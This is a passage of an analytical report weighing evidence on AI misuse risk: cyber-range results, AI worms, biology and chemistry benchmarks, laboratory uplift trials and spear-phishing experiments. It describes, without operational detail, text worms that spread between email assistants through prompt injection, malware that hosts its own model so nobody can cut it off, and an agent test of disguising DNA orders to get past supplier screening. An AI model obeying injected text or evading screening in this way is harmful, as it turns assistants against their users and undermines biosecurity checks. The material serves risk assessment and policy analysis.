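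The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so these figures compare what the models can do, not what the public could get from them. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An ordinary criminal in July may have found a weaker model that complied more useful than a stronger one that refused, depending on how well the hosts' safeguards worked.

If K3's one complete attack reflects a true success rate of one in ten, an attacker who ran the model ten times against similar undefended networks would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The runs would also be affordable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a full-length run on the range at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

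The benefit of restricting a model depends partly on how soon a substitute appears, and these results give a rough estimate of that time. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. K3 fits this pattern, as in July it got slightly further than Opus 4.6, which was released in February. An attacker may need only one success, so the delay that matters to them can differ from the lag in average performance. K3 completed the range about three months after Mythos Preview first did, though much less reliably than the best closed models of July.

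### A network with stronger defences

According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, because the strongest models were solving its older ones. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive research and has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones". Its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find.

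On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two models had solved its hardened cyber range. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had led on the older range in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

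A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines, though they still had no passwords. AISI had also turned off some of Windows' built-in protections, including Credential Guard, because they did not work well in the simulation. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to alarms.

Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the results provide no evidence "that a model could evade a capable security operations team", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. Many real networks are less secure than the simulated one, and small firms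 often have no security team.

Models may have improved least at evasion. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra succeeded on 100% of the tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on only 52% of the evasion tasks, compared with 51% for Sol. Astra also had no success against Irregular's fully hardened targets. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that tests now probably need live defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They concede that such tests cost much more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

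### Three things called AI worms

People use "AI worm" to mean an ordinary worm that a model helped to write, text that spreads from one AI assistant to another, or malware that queries a model while it runs. Withholding models would affect these three quite differently.

An ordinary worm contains no model, even if a model wrote its code. It spreads through flaws that its author chose in advance, and patching those flaws stops it. Restricting AI models could matter only before the worm is released, by denying its author a model that programs well.

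The closest laboratory evidence comes from tests of self-replication, which measure the skills a model would need to copy itself and keep running without human help. In RepliBench, a set of such tests that Black and colleagues published in 2025, leading models could write self-spreading programs and copy model weights out of weakly protected systems, but they struggled to set up copies that would last. Such tests split the job into controlled tasks and don't require a model to break into one unfamiliar machine after another, as a worm must.

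Text can spread like a worm between AI assistants because an assistant may treat words in an incoming message as an instruction. If following the instruction makes the assistant pass the text on, the next assistant may do the same. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated this in 2024 with "Morris II", named after a 1988 internet worm. In their laboratory, the text spread between AI email assistants and made them leak personal data and send spam.

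Newer assistants keep notes and settings in files and reread them later, so malicious text can persist there. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes how a message can cause a lasting infection this way, and attributes this to agents being unable to tell their owner's instructions from a stranger's. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports that earlier text worms each worked on only one kind of agent, and studies how they might spread across several. Keeping strong models away from attackers would do little to stop these worms, because the victims' own assistants spread them and a person could write the text by hand. The fix has to come mostly from the companies that build the assistants.

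Malware that queries a model can adapt to the machine it is on. In August 2025, the security company ESET found PromptLock and announced it as the first AI-powered ransomware, but it turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. As it ran, PromptLock used an open-weight model to write new scripts that could search a victim's files and copy or encrypt them. It did not spread by itself, so it was not a worm.

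Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built one that did spread. They released it into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, 15 separate times, and left it for a week each time without human help. On average it gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. (The paper gives the first figure as 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher percentage comes from dividing by 31.3, the average number of flaws the worm identified.)

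The worm examined each machine, identified possible flaws and tried attacks suited to them. It could also use flaws that became public after its model's training had ended. On three machines with such flaws, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the three flaws, though, the researchers had supplied public instructions for exploiting them, so the worm was adapting a published method.

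Only 44% of the worm's attempts to take over a machine succeeded, and most failures came from mistakes in the code it wrote. It spread because its many copies kept trying on a network where failed attempts had no consequences. Every machine had at least one planted weakness and could reach every other, and the researchers had installed no antivirus software, active firewall or intrusion detection. Even so, the worm needed about five days to reach half of the 33 machines, whereas WannaCry, a conventional worm, hit hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017.

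The researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The paper adds that familiar defences, such as dividing up a network, cancelling stolen passwords and patching, would still interrupt the worm's spread.

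### Malware that runs its own model

Closing an account stops malware that relies on a hosted model, and defenders can block or seize an attacker's own server. Guan and colleagues' worm can operate without either. When it infects a machine with a powerful enough graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most models, it can install a copy of its model there, and other infected machines send their requests to that copy. If defenders clean that machine, the others can switch to another copy. The worm used an unaltered open-weight model from 2025, so nobody can withdraw it.

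Model size limits this danger for now. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights (Park, 2026, *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes and fill at least 18 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few companies own that much hardware, and those that do might well notice a stranger using it. Copying the weights over a one-gigabit office connection would take more than three hours. The worm's model fits on one such GPU, so copying it would take at most about 11 minutes. An attacker who wants malware that no provider can cut off therefore has to accept a smaller and usually weaker model, which is partly why this worm wrote so much faulty code.

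Large GPUs are still unusual in offices. Guan and colleagues note that manufacturers have shipped millions of that class, but many are in cloud data centres and research clusters. The researchers designated 5 of the 33 machines in their test network as having one. In a company with none, the worm would have to send its model queries outside the network, where a firewall could block them. The main experiment did not really test this dependence on hardware, because the model ran on a shared pool of GPUs that was available throughout. In a separate installation test, the worm set up a working copy of its model in 22 of 32 attempts.

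The hardware barrier will weaken as small models improve. We can't predict how quickly from AISI's lag of four to seven months, because that figure covers models of any size, and a skill may take longer to reach a model that fits on one GPU. Guan and colleagues attribute much of their worm's success to its harness, and argue that earlier evaluations underrated small models by testing them with simpler software. Withholding the largest new models would not have stopped this worm. Decisions about releasing small open-weight models could affect later worms, but a developer who tests such a model without a good harness may not find out what it can do until after publishing it.

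## Tests of models alone: pathogens, toxins and chemical agents

Testers can let a model attack a practice network, but they can't have it make a dangerous virus to see whether the virus works. Steph Guerra of RAND says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, "You can't test biology end to end." Testers use substitutes, mostly written questions and design tasks that a model can do on a computer.

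### What written questions measure

The best-known substitute is the Virology Capabilities Test, from SecureBio, an organisation that evaluates models for biological risk. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which are mostly about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The questions cover methods with both peaceful and harmful uses, but leave out openly hazardous material. In April 2026 the test had 322 questions, some with images. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a July revision with 279 questions, 107 of which need no images.

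Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Guessing true or false at random for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024.

Experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions, partly because they had to judge every statement in a question correctly to get credit for it. An expert who judges each statement correctly 77% of the time will get a six-statement question right only about 21% of the time. At 90% per statement, the score rises to 53%. So a model that scores 52% may have a smaller lead in knowledge over the experts than the scores suggest.

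Models surpassed the experts some time ago. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model outscored every expert who had taken the virology test, though many of them had answered only some of the questions. Reflection AI, an American developer, later compared its own open-weight model, Beam, with twelve other models. The table combines both sets of results for the virology test and three related tests.

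| Test | Subject | Experts | Best open-weight model | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting in virology | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 52.0%, including images |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with pathogens of concern | 31% | 61% (Beam) | 64.7% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory methods | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 56.2% |
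| World-Class Biology | Rare expert knowledge, answered in free text | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 53.2% |

Small differences between the last two columns mean little, because the testers used different set-ups and sometimes different versions of the questions. But anyone can now download a model that outscores experts on written virology questions, so withholding a hosted model keeps little of this knowledge from an attacker. The tests also barely distinguish between models now. On the pathogen test, the five best open-weight models were within one percentage point of each other, and on the virology test, Kimi K3 scored no better than its predecessor, K2.6.

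A high score does not show that the model would help a beginner. An expert has chosen the details in each question, but a beginner whose experiment has failed may not notice the detail that matters. The beginner would also have to recognise wrong answers and carry out right ones by hand.

SecureBio also had three experienced biologists spend about 22 hours talking to GPT-5.5. Given the samples and aim of an unpublished study, the model proposed largely the same experiments the researchers had run. It also misread a scientific paper and kept defending the mistake until someone pointed it out. The biologists thought the model's caution probably limited how much it could help a novice, but that it might still help an experienced person choose a direction.

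### Agents that operate design software

Biologists also use specialised programs that predict how a mutation will change a virus or design proteins that don't exist in nature. Most of these programs take expertise to run. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that AI agents able to run them could let beginners use them and help skilled attackers develop more advanced threats.

Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND (2026) tested seven leading models, three of them open-weight, in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* They first asked 61 questions about which program suits a task, each once with a list of 53 options and once without. Many models were right about 80% of the time when a question named a function, such as designing a protein, but many scores fell to between 30% and 70% when the question described a risky goal and left the model to work out what kind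 of program was needed. Refusals explain some of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The two sets of questions covered different tasks, so some of the drop may be unrelated to the added context.

The researchers then gave the agents two programs to operate. One predicts which mutations help a virus escape antibodies, and the agents had to reproduce results its makers had published. The other designs proteins, and the agents had to redesign a harmless fluorescent protein and a surface protein from an influenza virus.

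The agents could generally use the software, but few finished the tasks every time. A single mistake, such as submitting a protein of the wrong length, often made an otherwise sensible attempt fail. Grok 4.3 frequently gave up because the computer had no GPU, although it had been told it could work without one. More biological guidance improved the agents' results on the fluorescent protein but worsened them on the influenza protein. The open-weight models did about as well as the closed ones on the fluorescent protein, though the task was too easy to reveal a gap between the best of each. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did not complete the influenza tasks, because they refused or a content filter stopped them.

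Nobody made any of these proteins in a laboratory, and Lee and colleagues did not assess whether the designs would work. Most designs from such software need filtering and laboratory screening to find one that does. The agents also had the programs already installed and used only one at a time, whereas a real project would combine several. The study may still understate what a person could do with an agent, because each agent received a single instruction, and a user watching it could have corrected many of the mistakes.

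Refusals make such tests hard to interpret. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, an earlier test of the same kind, three of six models refused every task, so their scores did not measure their ability. When SecureBio gave ABLE to GPT-5.5, the model often refused a task and then solved part of it.

One test measures whether an AI agent can disguise a hazardous DNA sequence to get it past suppliers' screening, a later safeguard against misuse. Kimi K3 had the highest average score in Reflection AI's comparison, at 46.2%. Other models graded the answers and nobody ordered any DNA, so the result does not establish that a real supplier would have missed the order.

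### Chemistry

There is much less evidence on chemistry. The best-known study, from 2022, predates ChatGPT. Urbina and co-authors took drug-design software that normally avoids toxic molecules and had it look for them instead. It proposed tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review, reports that the candidates included known chemical warfare agents and new structures that the software predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers never made or tested any of them, and published the work as a warning.

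Each candidate was only a molecular structure with a predicted toxicity, and the prediction may be wrong. To turn one into a weapon, someone would have to work out how to make it, obtain the ingredients, avoid being poisoned, produce enough of it, keep it stable and spread it. The Aum Shinrikyo cult used sarin, which chemists had known about since the 1930s. The cult struggled to produce and deliver it, and a list of new molecules would not have solved those problems. The 2022 study is also weak evidence for restricting language models, because it used a specialised drug-design program.

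Newer chemical tests mostly consist of questions. The most common is the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which has 408 four-option multiple-choice questions and excludes anything too sensitive to publish. Reflection AI found that open-weight models scored between 58.6% and 78.2% on it, while random guessing would score 25%. It reported no expert score for comparison. The questions are public, so they may have been in the models' training data.

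Amazon used the same questions in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) and found the model's results typical of leading models. It added a test with images of chemicals, for which experts wrote both safe and dangerous requests. That test partly measures whether the model refuses requests, rather than its knowledge.

*ChemInsight* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that a model that can recall facts is also competent. It groups 203 hard questions into 50 bundles and measures how far a model gets through multi-step problems. Scores were consistently low, even for eight of the latest reasoning models. But the questions cover chemistry in general, so the results are only indirect evidence about weapons.

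None of these tests compares models with working chemists on practical laboratory problems, the way the virology test compares them with virologists. Reflection AI's own safety assessment also tested biology more extensively than chemistry. It included seven tests and a small trial with people for biology, and for chemistry a single set of multiple-choice questions, supplemented by an outside evaluation.

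### What developers conclude about their own models

In July 2025 OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and run software, as "High" for biological and chemical risk. Under OpenAI's policy, a model rated High could meaningfully help a person with basic training to create a known threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this but could not rule it out, so it applied the rating as a precaution and added safeguards.

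In 2026, Anthropic concluded that its most capable model, without safeguards, could give significant help with known agents but could not yet give comparable help with novel ones. No outside evaluator appears to have confirmed this. The company has nonetheless limited what customers get. The Irish Times reported in September that Fable, Anthropic's leading model, redirects most biology and chemistry requests to the older Opus 4.8.

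Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", although the model scored about 30 percentage points above the expert figures on both the virology and the pathogen tests. The company was judging how much risk Beam adds beyond comparable open-weight models, so its rating could stay the same while total risk rose. OpenAI's "High" rating instead concerns how much a model could help a novice.

Companies that sell or promote the models made all three judgments, and outsiders have few ways to check them. Jasper Götting, SecureBio's head of AI research, told the newspaper that a jump in hacking ability is easy to detect, while detecting one in biology would typically take slow and costly laboratory experiments. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that scientists do not yet agree on how large the risk is. Sara Hooker and co-authors, some of them at the AI developer Cohere, reviewed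 earlier research, called it often speculative, and judged that the models of the time posed no immediate risk.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Much of the disagreement is about whether would-be attackers lack written guidance or tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* gives the examples of muscle memory and sense memory, which delicate laboratory procedures depend on.

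Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that the need for this kind of knowledge still keeps novices from making biological weapons. Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. Its designers sent samples and extensive written protocols to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, but the staff there could not produce it until some of the designers came to work alongside them. Adapting the process to the site took another three years, for a total of five. She argues that a beginner with a chatbot would need even more help than these trained staff with full instructions, and could not tell when the chatbot was wrong.

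Ouagrham-Gormley adds that some skills belong to a team and disappear when the team breaks up. She also objects that most assessments stop at making the biological agent, although production, stabilisation and delivery come after that. This objection is strong for anthrax, which a state has to produce in bulk because it does not normally spread between people. It is weaker for a contagious virus, which needs much less production because infected people spread it.

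In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that tacit knowledge is not a dependable barrier. They divide technical success into separate capabilities, many of which a model could explain in words. Their historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist, who had no scientific training but carried out difficult chemical syntheses and built a bomb. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay about the paper, his notes describe how he chose between alternatives and repeatedly solved unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses. They also questioned three models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA and judged the models' guidance accurate.

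Breivik's case shows that a determined amateur can acquire some practical skills alone. But he learned from the internet, without a language model, so his case is weak evidence of how much a model adds. He also made explosives, and even if his chemistry was complex, growing a virus may require different skills. The models' answers in the poliovirus conversations were assessed, but no novice tried to follow them in a laboratory.

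The two sides disagree partly about what counts as tacit knowledge. SecureBio says its virology test covers it, but Ouagrham-Gormley argues that much of it cannot be written down, in which case no written test could measure that part. Brent and McKelvey would reply that an attacker needs only enough skill to succeed, however he acquires it. Better scores on written tests cannot settle this. If Brent and McKelvey are right, beginners with a model should do noticeably better at the laboratory bench than beginners with only the internet, and a trial with people can measure that difference.

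## Trials with people: laboratory work and weapons planning

In the best trials of uplift, researchers randomly assign some participants a model and others only the internet. Random assignment makes the two groups roughly equal in ability and motivation, so the model is the likely cause of any difference in results too large to be explained by chance. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, notes that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists in early 2025, but that it was still unclear at the time whether such a model could help novices do laboratory work that was otherwise beyond them.

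These trials are rare because they are slow and expensive. The largest ran for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory and used about 22,600 hours of paid participant time. Researchers also have to set harmless tasks that need similar skills. These tasks leave out much of the path that Steph Guerra describes in an interview with RAND: obtaining materials, building and testing the agent, turning it into a weapon and releasing it.

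### Planning exercises in 2024

In the early trials, people planned an attack on paper. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had teams of experts play terrorists. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Judges scored the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale. According to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, plans made with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.64). RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of an attack.

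RAND's exercise could reliably have detected only a very large effect. It recruited 15 teams, according to Walsh (2024), who criticised the study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Even if RAND had split them equally into assisted and unassisted teams, it could have reliably detected a benefit from the model only if more than nine in ten assisted teams outscored the average unassisted team. DailyAI also reported that no team produced a workable plan, so the judges were scoring only unworkable ones.

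OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a similar trial with individuals. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, gave them all internet access, and gave half of each group GPT-4 as well. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and said it was too small to be conclusive. Each comparison had about 25 people per group, so the trial could probably have detected only a large effect.

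Walsh argued that neither study was conclusive and that both were more useful as guides to designing better ones. He was right about the statistics, and his objection applies equally to anyone who cited OpenAI's small increase as a warning. Both studies also tested only written work. Los Alamos National Laboratory gave this as a reason for its own study with OpenAI, in which employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a marker molecule, some with an AI system and some with only the internet.

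### Eight weeks at the bench

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe earlier laboratory studies as short or limited to ten or fewer people. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. After giving everyone four hours of training in using language models, they randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the providers' safety filters off.

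The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence, which imitates making a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that does not cause disease. The researchers kept the tasks separate so that nobody carried out the whole process. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

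The table shows how many people succeeded. Some of the percentages are worked out from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring an RNA sample | 7% | 10% |
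| **All three core tasks** | **6.6% (5 people)** | **5.2% (4 people)** |

The last row is the outcome the researchers chose in advance, and it shows no benefit from the models. But this result depends on very few people. In the model group, 14 people produced the virus and 12 assembled the DNA, while only 4 completed all three core tasks. If two more had, the model group would have done better than the comparison group.

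The models seem to have helped most with growing cells, where people who had them succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), though it was significant among those who attended at least 35 sessions. That second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who attended that often are no longer a random sample, and the researchers didn't correct for making several comparisons.

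Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. More people in the model group than in the other group reached every step except completing the DNA task. The results are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step in a task has passed the earlier ones, but they suggest that models helped people get started. That would matter to an attacker who could keep working after eight weeks.

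Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the weeks, those with models came to see them as less useful, while those without grew more convinced that a model would have helped.

### What the intervals rule out

For the core sequence, the success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If we take the internet group's 6.6% as the true rate without a model, the true rate with one could be between 1.6% and 17%. The result is therefore compatible with models considerably reducing a novice's chance of success or more than doubling it.

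Hong and colleagues had expected a much larger effect. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, and chose a sample large enough to give the trial a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Far fewer people finished, which made smaller effects hard to detect. If models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

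The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical analysis that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that a novice is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind with a model as without one, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit happens to match that of the other interval, but this one is for a single task, not the whole sequence. By this estimate, a novice with a 20% chance of succeeding at a task without a model would have a 28% chance with one, with an interval from 15% to 52%. The analysis gives a probability of about 85% that models help at all.

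The interval makes a fivefold or tenfold increase per task very unlikely for these people and these models, but it does not exclude a doubling or no increase at all. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the outcome they registered beforehand.

Multiplying the estimate by itself for each step of a longer project would also be a mistake. Three tasks at 1.42 each would give a ratio of 2.9, but the ratio for the three core tasks together was only 1.32 in the same analysis. One reason is that the same people tended to succeed across tasks, so help with one task often went to somebody who would have passed or failed the next one anyway.

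A bigger trial would narrow the range, but detecting small effects requires many participants. Researchers would need about 2,400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.42-fold rise from 6.6%. They would need more than 60,000 to detect a rise of half a percentage point, the figure used in the hypothetical pathogen example earlier.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The low success rates could mean that novices lacked tacit knowledge or that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

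*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks to find where the DNA task had gone wrong. Before starting the lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method of joining them, which can be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had also requested wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more chose the wrong joining method. Only 29 people did the lab work with a design that could have succeeded, and 12 of them succeeded.

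That is a success rate of 41% for the handwork, compared with 21% if all 56 had started with a workable design. Lack of skill was still a serious obstacle, and so were the models' mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

Better advice might have raised the model group's completion rate to 32%, about 1.75 times the internet group's 18%. This rough estimate assumes that all 60 people in the model group who requested materials had started with a workable design and that 41% of them had succeeded, so that about 25 of the 77 completed the task. The estimate is probably too high, because people who recognised the right design may also have been better at lab work. But it also assumes that a newer model would help only with the design, and not with failures at the bench or with getting more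 people to start.

In the trial, more than half of the people with only the internet managed to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had thought would be hard without a teacher. This fits the view of Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, that people can pick up basic laboratory skills within weeks, while expert judgment takes years. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were difficult for nearly everyone, with or without a model.

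### Trials on a computer, and trials that are missing

Novices gain much more from models on written work than on laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answer hard biology questions over two months, alternately with and without models. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming skills did longer computing tasks. Most of the models were of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

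Novices' overall accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio; accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts without models scored 22.2%. Models did not help on one long virology task for which everyone had received the key scientific paper, so a model may add little when a novice already has the right document.

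Novices with models usually scored lower than the models did alone, for example 25% against 49% on the molecular biology test. The novices evidently failed to recognise or use some correct answers, which may also explain why high test scores led to so little success in the laboratory. The study is limited because most of the written results come from ten people, who knew when they had a model and may have tried harder with it.

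Developers have run similar trials before releasing models. Anthropic tested whether novices could make better plans for acquiring biological weapons with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, it found a notable improvement, which contributed to its decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They also say that earlier trials of uplift were extremely small, some with 8 to 10 participants. A small trial can be a reasonable basis for a company to take precautions, but it can't give a reliable estimate of how much a model helps.

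No published laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to come close to the scale of Hong and colleagues' study, and Reflection AI's human trial of Beam was small. No controlled trial appears to have been published for chemistry, so claims about how much models help with chemical weapons rest on test questions and inference from biology.

### Two readings of the laboratory trial

The trial does count against the more alarming predictions. Forecasters had expected 27% of the model group to finish the core sequence, but 5.2% did. Participants also had a stocked laboratory, safe working arrangements and models without safety filters, none of which an attacker could count on. If mid-2025 models could turn beginners into competent virologists, some sign of it should have appeared in the last row of the table. Some people go further and take the lack of a significant effect to mean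 that there is no case for restricting models on biological grounds.

But a trial that would miss a doubling of the odds about two times in three cannot show that the effect is zero. In the invented pathogen example, a rise of 0.03 percentage points was enough to justify restriction. If a novice group had a 0.1% chance of success without a model, and the ratio of 1.42 applied to the whole attack, the chance would rise to 0.142%, an increase of 0.042 points. No feasible trial could detect such a change, so the case for restriction would depend mostly on how much harm an attack could do and whether attackers have a substitute for the model.

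Others dismiss the trial because its models were old, it lasted only eight weeks and its sample was small. The models' age is the most serious objection. The trial ended in August 2025 and the results appeared six months later, and Rodriguez and colleagues have shown that the advice models give has improved since. Open-weight models have also caught up with those in the trial. Kimi K3's score on the molecular biology test is ten points above what Zhang and colleagues recorded for models alone, although the two may have faced different versions of the questions. The trial therefore gives a fair idea of the help anyone can now get from AI, but it is a poor guide to the models that developers are deciding whether to release.

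Taken too far, though, this reading makes the danger impossible to disprove, because every laboratory trial will test models that are out of date by publication and will be too short or too small to exclude some effect. Anyone who would have cited a large increase as grounds for restriction should lower their estimate of the danger at least a little when a trial finds a small increase. Even with better advice, people also still have to do the hands-on work, and most who had a workable design failed at it.

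I give more weight to the estimate of 1.42 than to either slogan. It suggests that mid-2025 models gave novices modest help and that newer ones probably give more. Repeating the trial with newer models could show how much more.

### Novices and trained scientists

Nearly all of this evidence concerns beginners, but the same help may be more dangerous when given to trained people. A scientist can ask a precise question, notice when the answer is wrong and act on a correct one. Trained people also start with a better chance of success, so the same proportional increase adds more risk. For example, if a model multiplies each group's chance by 1.42, a novice group's chance might rise from 0.1% to 0.142%, a gain of 0.042 percentage points, while a trained group's might rise from 5% to 7.1%, a gain of 2.1 points. Helping one such trained group would add as much risk as helping 50 novice groups.

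AI agents could widen this gap between experts and novices. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that they can "raise the ceiling" by letting experts test and improve far more designs. Having more designs would be of little use to a novice who cannot yet keep cells alive.

The opposite is also plausible, because experts already know much of what a model could tell them and far more people are novices. The trials do little to settle this. In OpenAI's 2024 study, the experts gained more than the students, but neither gain was conclusive. When Hong and colleagues tested people on growing cells, they found no sign that those with more biology experience benefited more from models, but all the participants were close to beginners. A trial with trained biologists, on harmless tasks just beyond their experience, would be more informative than another one with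 undergraduates.

Keeping a model from the general public stops mostly novices. A trained scientist with a university post would probably pass the checks for trusted access, and the five worrying cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 all involved scientists, according to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026). Vetting users by credentials may therefore admit the people a model could help most, so the developer may also need to monitor what they do with it.

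## Trials with people: phishing and hacking

Phishing is easier to test on people than weapons planning, because researchers can send a harmless message and count who clicks the link. They have done this with thousands of people. Controlled trials of people trying to hack into computer systems are much rarer.

### The 54% figure

The most quoted trial, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), had only 101 participants, recruited through flyers and email lists at universities. The researchers told them to expect targeted marketing emails, then randomly assigned them to four groups.

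| Group | How the email was made | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | Adapted from real spam, same text for everyone | 12% |
| Human experts | One offer of research work, same text for everyone | 54% |
| Automated | A model researched each person and wrote a separate email | 54% |
| Automated, with human editing | The same, but a person could correct it | 56% |

The automated emails cost about four cents each. When the researchers did the same work by hand for four people, it took them 34 minutes per person.

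Each group had only about 25 people. The 54% for automated emails is 14 people out of 26, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. The gap between spam and the other emails is too large to be luck, but the true rates for the model and the experts, which tied in the trial, could differ by 25 points in either direction. The experts also wrote one message for their whole group, while the model tailored each of its emails, so the trial doesn't show that a model can tailor a message as well as a person can.

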